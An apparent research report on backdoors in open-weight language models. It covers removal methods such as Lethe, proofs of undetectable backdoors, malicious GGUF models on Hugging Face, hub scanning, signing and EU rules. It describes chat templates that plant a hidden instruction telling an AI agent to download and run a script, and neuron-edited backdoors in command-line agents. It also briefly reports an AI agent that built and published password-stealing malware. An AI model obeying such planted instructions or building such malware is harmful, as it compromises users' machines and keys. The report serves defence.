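A user who can easily remove backdoors doesn't need to know which models have them. The simplest approach is to train the model further on clean examples. Fine-mixing first blends the suspect model's weights with those of the original base model, then trains the result on a small clean dataset. Lethe, a method by Chen, Sun and colleagues, fine-tunes a separate clean model from the same base and merges it with the suspect one. At inference, it also adds dictionary definitions of key words to the prompt to draw the model's attention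 away from any trigger.

The table combines two tests on Llama 2 models. The fixed-sentence results come from the PEFTGuard study. The other test used a trigger with several parts, all of which had to appear.

| Trigger | Treatment | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Fixed sentence | Further training | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Fixed sentence | Preference training | 0% | 64.6% |
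| Fixed sentence | Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |
| Several parts | None | 100% | 91.3% |
| Several parts | Further training | 100% | 93.1% |
| Several parts | Lethe | 3.1% | 93.0% |

Further training nearly removed one backdoor but had no effect on the other, so users can't rely on it to remove backdoors. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks made at another stage.

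Lethe did better across a wider range of attacks. It brought the attack success rate below 7% for all five attacks on classification tasks. In chat, the highest remaining rate was 16%, down from 75%. The clean model took about 20 to 35 minutes to train, but ordinary fine-tuning took at least two and a half hours.

Lethe changed the accuracy of two models without backdoors by less than one percentage point, so a user could apply it to every download and avoid false alarms. But in one chat test on a backdoored model, it lowered the quality score from 93% to 79%.

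The method can also take whole layers from either model instead of blending the weights. This module substitution scored 91.0 on a combined measure of protection and accuracy, compared with 91.4 for blending.

Lethe is difficult to use mainly because it requires clean data for the same task, as well as the base model. Chen and colleagues designed it for a customer who pays someone else to fine-tune a model and still has the training data. Lethe normally uses a tenth of that data, but a person who downloads an adapter from a stranger usually has none of it. When another language model wrote the clean examples instead, the attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 6.7%, and accuracy fell from 93% to 86%.

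Attackers can also design attacks to resist Lethe's merge. For one such attack, the attack success rate after treatment was 8.6% in the paper's text and 15.3% in its table. The researchers didn't test Lethe against *BadMerging* or the other attacks built to survive merging, which could well be harder to dilute.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors above rely on the attacker leaving some recognisable sign. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker need not leave one. In the two-answer classifiers they study, an attacker with a secret key can slightly alter any input to make the model give the opposite answer. Each proof shows that a test able to find the backdoor in a reasonable time could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve that quickly.

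| Model | What the inspector can see | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to inputs | Forging a digital signature |
| A classifier built on random Fourier features | All the weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems |
| A network with one hidden layer of random features | All the weights and training data | Finding a hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) |

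With digital signatures, the attacker adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input. Anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can create one, so trying out inputs won't reveal the backdoor. Someone who can read the weights might notice the added check, so the proof that the backdoor can't be found by testing inputs matters more for a model behind a web service than for one with open weights.

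The other two proofs apply when the inspector can see everything. In the models these proofs cover, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training only learns how to combine its outputs. The attacker trains normally on the normal data and changes only how they choose the random numbers. No efficient test can tell these numbers from numbers chosen honestly.

These two proofs rule out a detector that works for every kind of model. Neither covers a transformer or a LoRA adapter, so they don't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a community fine-tune.

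Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more encouraging result for defenders facing attackers who only poison data. If labelled examples are enough to teach a model when to misbehave, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule too. In tests on models with seven to nine billion parameters, both the attacker and the defender could train a model to learn a simple secret rule. With a cryptographically hard rule, the defender did no better than chance, but the attacker couldn't install the backdoor either.

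This has limited use because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and finding them is usually the main difficulty. The proof also does not cover model poisoning.

### Removal when detection is impossible

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. A few more rounds of training might disrupt it, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that signature-based backdoors can survive this. They also considered adding random noise to each input, which can work if the user knows how large a change the attacker makes to activate the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan around it.

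Goldwasser and three co-authors later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it, if the correct answers follow a known type of mathematical rule.

Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0 when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 58, and asks the model about 65 and 58 instead. The answers are 195 and 174, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the input that activates the backdoor. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against occasional wrong answers, as long as the model is right about most inputs.

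Nobody knows of such a rule for open-ended text, so users of language models have to rely on methods such as Lethe, which have worked in tests but have not been proven to work.

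## What model hubs, maintainers and users can and cannot rely on

Model hubs scan uploads for malicious code, and signatures can show who published a file and whether it has changed since. Neither reveals a backdoor in the weights. Attackers have repeatedly used public hubs to spread malware, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker using one to spread a backdoor in learned weights. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone is looking for them. Limiting what a model can do will protect most users more than trusting that somebody has checked it.

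### Attacks on hubs so far

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, which found five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

All five were GGUF files, a format people use to run models on their own computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model receives. A template can add instructions the user never sees.

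Two of the models came from one account. The attacker had added a remote access trojan (a program that gives someone else control of a computer) after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The templates were clean at first, but a few days later the attacker changed them so that the model began every answer with a command that started the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models came from a second account. When a message contained a common phrase, their template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

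That second attack works much like a backdoor, since it has a trigger, but the hidden behaviour is in a readable template, not in the weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild such a file without the harmful parts, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove a learned backdoor.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Düzgün read 572,184 chat templates without running them, and that antivirus and file scanners had raised no alert about the trojan. The scan didn't test what any model had learned. The count of five in 3.27 million therefore covers two kinds of tampering and can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors.

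Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report. A copy of one model was still available on Ollama, which also distributes models.

Other recent attacks also relied on code. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) describes 31 malicious repositories that the company Pluto Security found, with over 32,000 downloads in total. Most of the downloads were of a repository presented as a small Qwen model, which contained only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent published models that stole passwords and keys, and that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

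Both campaigns were discovered partly because the attackers made mistakes. Pluto Security found the first wave of one campaign because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. In the other, the AI agent ran its own malware and published its operator's keys.

### Why the lack of reports proves little

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that poisoned weights have already spread "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers uploaded to show that this could be done. In November 2026, Microsoft published a way to plant a backdoor by editing a handful of neurons. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that the company hadn't yet seen anyone use this technique in an attack. Microsoft's statement doesn't cover other kinds of backdoors in weights.

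The more likely people are to find and report such a backdoor, the more the lack of reports suggests that none is circulating. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one is. If people would find and report one 90% of the time, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably much closer to 5%, because hubs don't search for these backdoors.

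A better argument that such backdoors are rare is that most known attackers wanted passwords, money or control of a computer, and bundled code gets them these more easily and reliably than training a model does. This could change as more people let models run commands. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a command-line agent by changing fewer than ten neurons, without training the model.

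They also report a way to detect these edits, which flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. At that false-positive rate, scanning every repository on Hugging Face would raise more than 317,000 false alarms. The scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) classified four of five backdoored models correctly but also rated all 17 clean models "suspicious". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports reading part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models, but from none of the 16 whose maker had prepared for the method.

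A search for malicious models might reasonably start with "abliterated" models, which have had their tendency to refuse requests removed. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as abliterated or uncensored. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, mostly from individuals. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights is not evidence of a backdoor.

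### What hubs check

Hugging Face's checks mainly look for code and leaked passwords. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* stated in July 2026 that a malware scanner checks every file each time someone changes the repository. The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and Cisco supplies a version adapted to AI files. But KIberblick reported in November that the documentation limits this scan to files under 2 GB. If so, the scan skips the weight files of most language models, and the trojan was in the weights.

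A second check covers pickle, a file format that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the outside functions each pickle file calls, so users can look for suspicious ones. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan model files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog says the scanner detects "malicious behavior" in models, but this means code inside the file, not the model's answers. Since October 2025, the same pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs. A separate scan looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in their files.

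The documentation lists no check for a backdoor in the weights. A green badge on a file therefore means that some scanners found no code they recognised as malicious.

The scanners can miss even malicious code. Antipov reports that Protect AI's and JFrog's tools missed the cryptocurrency miner because it was ordinary Python code with no known malware. Users can avoid much of this risk by choosing safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, and by refusing to run code that comes with a model. But SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's software that let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had forbidden it.

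Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face hasn't changed what model hubs, maintainers and users can rely on. Huang (2026) announced the $12.93 billion deal in September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* and said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but named no new checks. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still need regulators' approval.

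### What signatures and lineage records prove

To sign a model, the publisher's software calculates a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user can recalculate the hashes and check the signature. A match shows that whoever holds the key signed exactly these files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models in 2025, and Hugging Face lets uploaders sign each change to a repository. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that hubs enforce signing.

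Signing models would stop an attacker from replacing a well-known developer's model on a copy of the hub. It wouldn't have stopped the trojan, because the attacker owned the account and could have signed both the clean template and the harmful one. It also can't expose a backdoor that was already in the model when its maker signed it.

A hash is more useful once someone has identified a bad file. KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama because its hash matched the one Düzgün had published. A user can also record the hash of a version they have checked and refuse later versions until they have checked those too. Someone who had done this on 24 November would have avoided the harmful template, but the file on their disk would still have contained the trojan.

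A lineage record lists the models that a new model was made from. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally fills it in, so others have to verify it. They can often do this for a merge by repeating it. If the maintainer publishes the configuration file, any random seed and the hashes of the source models, the repeated merge should produce almost identical weights. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it also requires the training data and far more computing power.

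A record of a model's sources can be accurate even if one of those sources is poisoned. The record is mainly useful after somebody finds a backdoor, when maintainers can look up which merges contain the affected model and rebuild them without it.

### Who has a legal duty

The EU AI Act places few duties on people who fine-tune and share models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the person can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

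Hardly any community project comes close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so fully fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes roughly 1/150,000 of the original computing. The threshold is about 50,000 times higher. A merge involves no training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. Training a model from scratch is different, because the guidelines generally treat a model that produces text as general-purpose once its training reaches $10^{23}$ operations. Covenant-72B took about $4.8\times10^{23}$, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token. When a group builds a model together, the guidelines usually regard the group's coordinator as the provider.

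Providers who cross the threshold mainly have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act exempts many open-source providers from part of the documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to carry out adversarial testing. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, calls for measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, where appropriate. So the duty to guard against a poisoned adapter falls mostly on a company that builds it into such a product, with very little on the volunteer who uploaded it.

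The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025 that separates data poisoning from model poisoning. It also separates attacks that make a model worse in general from those that plant a backdoor. It counts both malicious updates in federated learning and tampered models from third parties as model poisoning. The taxonomy gives organisations a shared vocabulary and a list of possible defences, but nobody is legally obliged to follow it.

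### Options for organisers, maintainers and users

In the table, "openness" means how easily strangers can contribute and how freely people can use what they contribute.

| Who decides | Option | Protection | Cost | Loss of openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser of a shared run | Clip updates and apply a robust rule | Limits a minority's influence in each round | Little extra computing | Unusual contributors may lose their influence |
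| Organiser of a shared run | Accept data instead of weights | Rules out altered weights, but not poisoned examples | The organiser pays for all the training | Excludes people who can't share their data |
| Organiser of a shared run | Publish every update | Lets contributors check the server's work | Storage and downloads | Excludes people whose updates might reveal private data |
| Maintainer of a merge | Test each merged version | Can catch a general loss of refusals, but seldom a secret trigger | Some computing per version | None |
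| Maintainer of a merge | Clip large task vectors | Weakens attacks that rely on large changes | Part of the gain from merging | None |
| Maintainer of a merge | Publish hashes of all the source models | Makes a bad source easier to trace and remove | A few minutes | None |
| User of an adapter | Refuse bundled code and supply a known chat template | Stops most of the attacks seen on hubs | A few minutes | Rules out models that need their own code |
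| User of an adapter | Keep to one checked version | Keeps out later changes | Checking every update | None |
| User of an adapter | Restrict what the model may do | Limits the damage from any backdoor that needs tools | Less convenience | None |

An organiser's most important decision is whether to accept weights from contributors. A volunteer project that trains a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch has to accept them, because no participant could pay for the training alone. Fine-tuning an adapter for a small model may take only a few hours on one GPU, so the organiser can often collect examples from contributors and do the training. Attackers then cannot submit scaled or altered updates, which are their most powerful method, and the organiser can read the data before using it.

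The organiser could also limit how many examples each person may supply. The *SilentCall* backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples to work reliably, so a limit of 100 per person would force such an attacker to open at least eight accounts. But some adapter backdoors need only about 15 examples, so the limit would have no effect on them.

Hospitals and other groups that can't pool their data have to exchange updates, but they can at least keep strangers out.

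A maintainer who merges public models has fewer good options, because the contributors have already finished their work and robust rules don't work well for merging. Simple precautions are still worth taking, and the maintainer loses little by leaving out a model of unknown origin if a known developer offers a similar one. The maintainer should also write the merged model's chat template or copy it from the original developer. Otherwise, a harmful template from one of the source models could end up in the merge even if the weights are clean.

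The best protection for a user is to limit what the model can do, because this works even if nobody finds the backdoor. The fake instructions in the second attack on Hugging Face and the command-line backdoors that Hu and colleagues trained could do nothing unless an agent had permission to run commands. ThreatRoundup recommends running such agents only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's files and accounts. This doesn't help if the harm is in the answer itself, such as bad medical advice or insecure code that the user copies into a product. A person or a separate program then has to check the output, and users who can't arrange this should use a model from a developer they have reason to trust.

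### Identity checks or open admission

Organisers disagree about whether to let anyone join. The main argument for identity checks is that they limit fake accounts. Requiring people to register under a real name, or to build up a record of useful work first, makes each extra identity harder to create. It also gives the organiser someone to hold responsible. The account behind the trojan was new, and KIberblick advises users to check how long an account has been active before they trust it.

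People who favour open admission reply that many volunteers have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some live under governments that punish certain kinds of work, some have employers who wouldn't approve, and some don't want to send a passport to a hobby project. Admission rules may also exclude the only person who can supply data in a rare language. Reputation doesn't stop a patient attacker, either. One attacker spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer on XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, before planting a software backdoor in it in 2024.

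Whether identity checks help depends partly on how many accounts an attacker would otherwise open. Suppose an open project has 20 honest volunteers, and eight would leave if they had to identify themselves. With checks, an attacker limited to one account and joining the remaining 12 makes up 7.7% of the group. Without checks, an attacker makes up 4.8% of the group with one account, 9.1% with two, and a third with ten. In this example, checks increase the share of an attacker who would open only one account, but reduce it if the attacker would open a second, which takes a few minutes on most hubs.

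A project can also require contributors to be more trusted only in roles where they could do more harm. Anonymous volunteers might suggest examples, report faults and test finished versions, while only people with a known identity or a long record may submit weights. INTELLECT-2 came close to this by letting contributors generate answers while a central cluster did the training. Volunteers in such a project have less say in the result, and some will prefer a project that lets them train. They also have to trust the few people who control the weights, any of whom could plant a backdoor more easily than an outsider.
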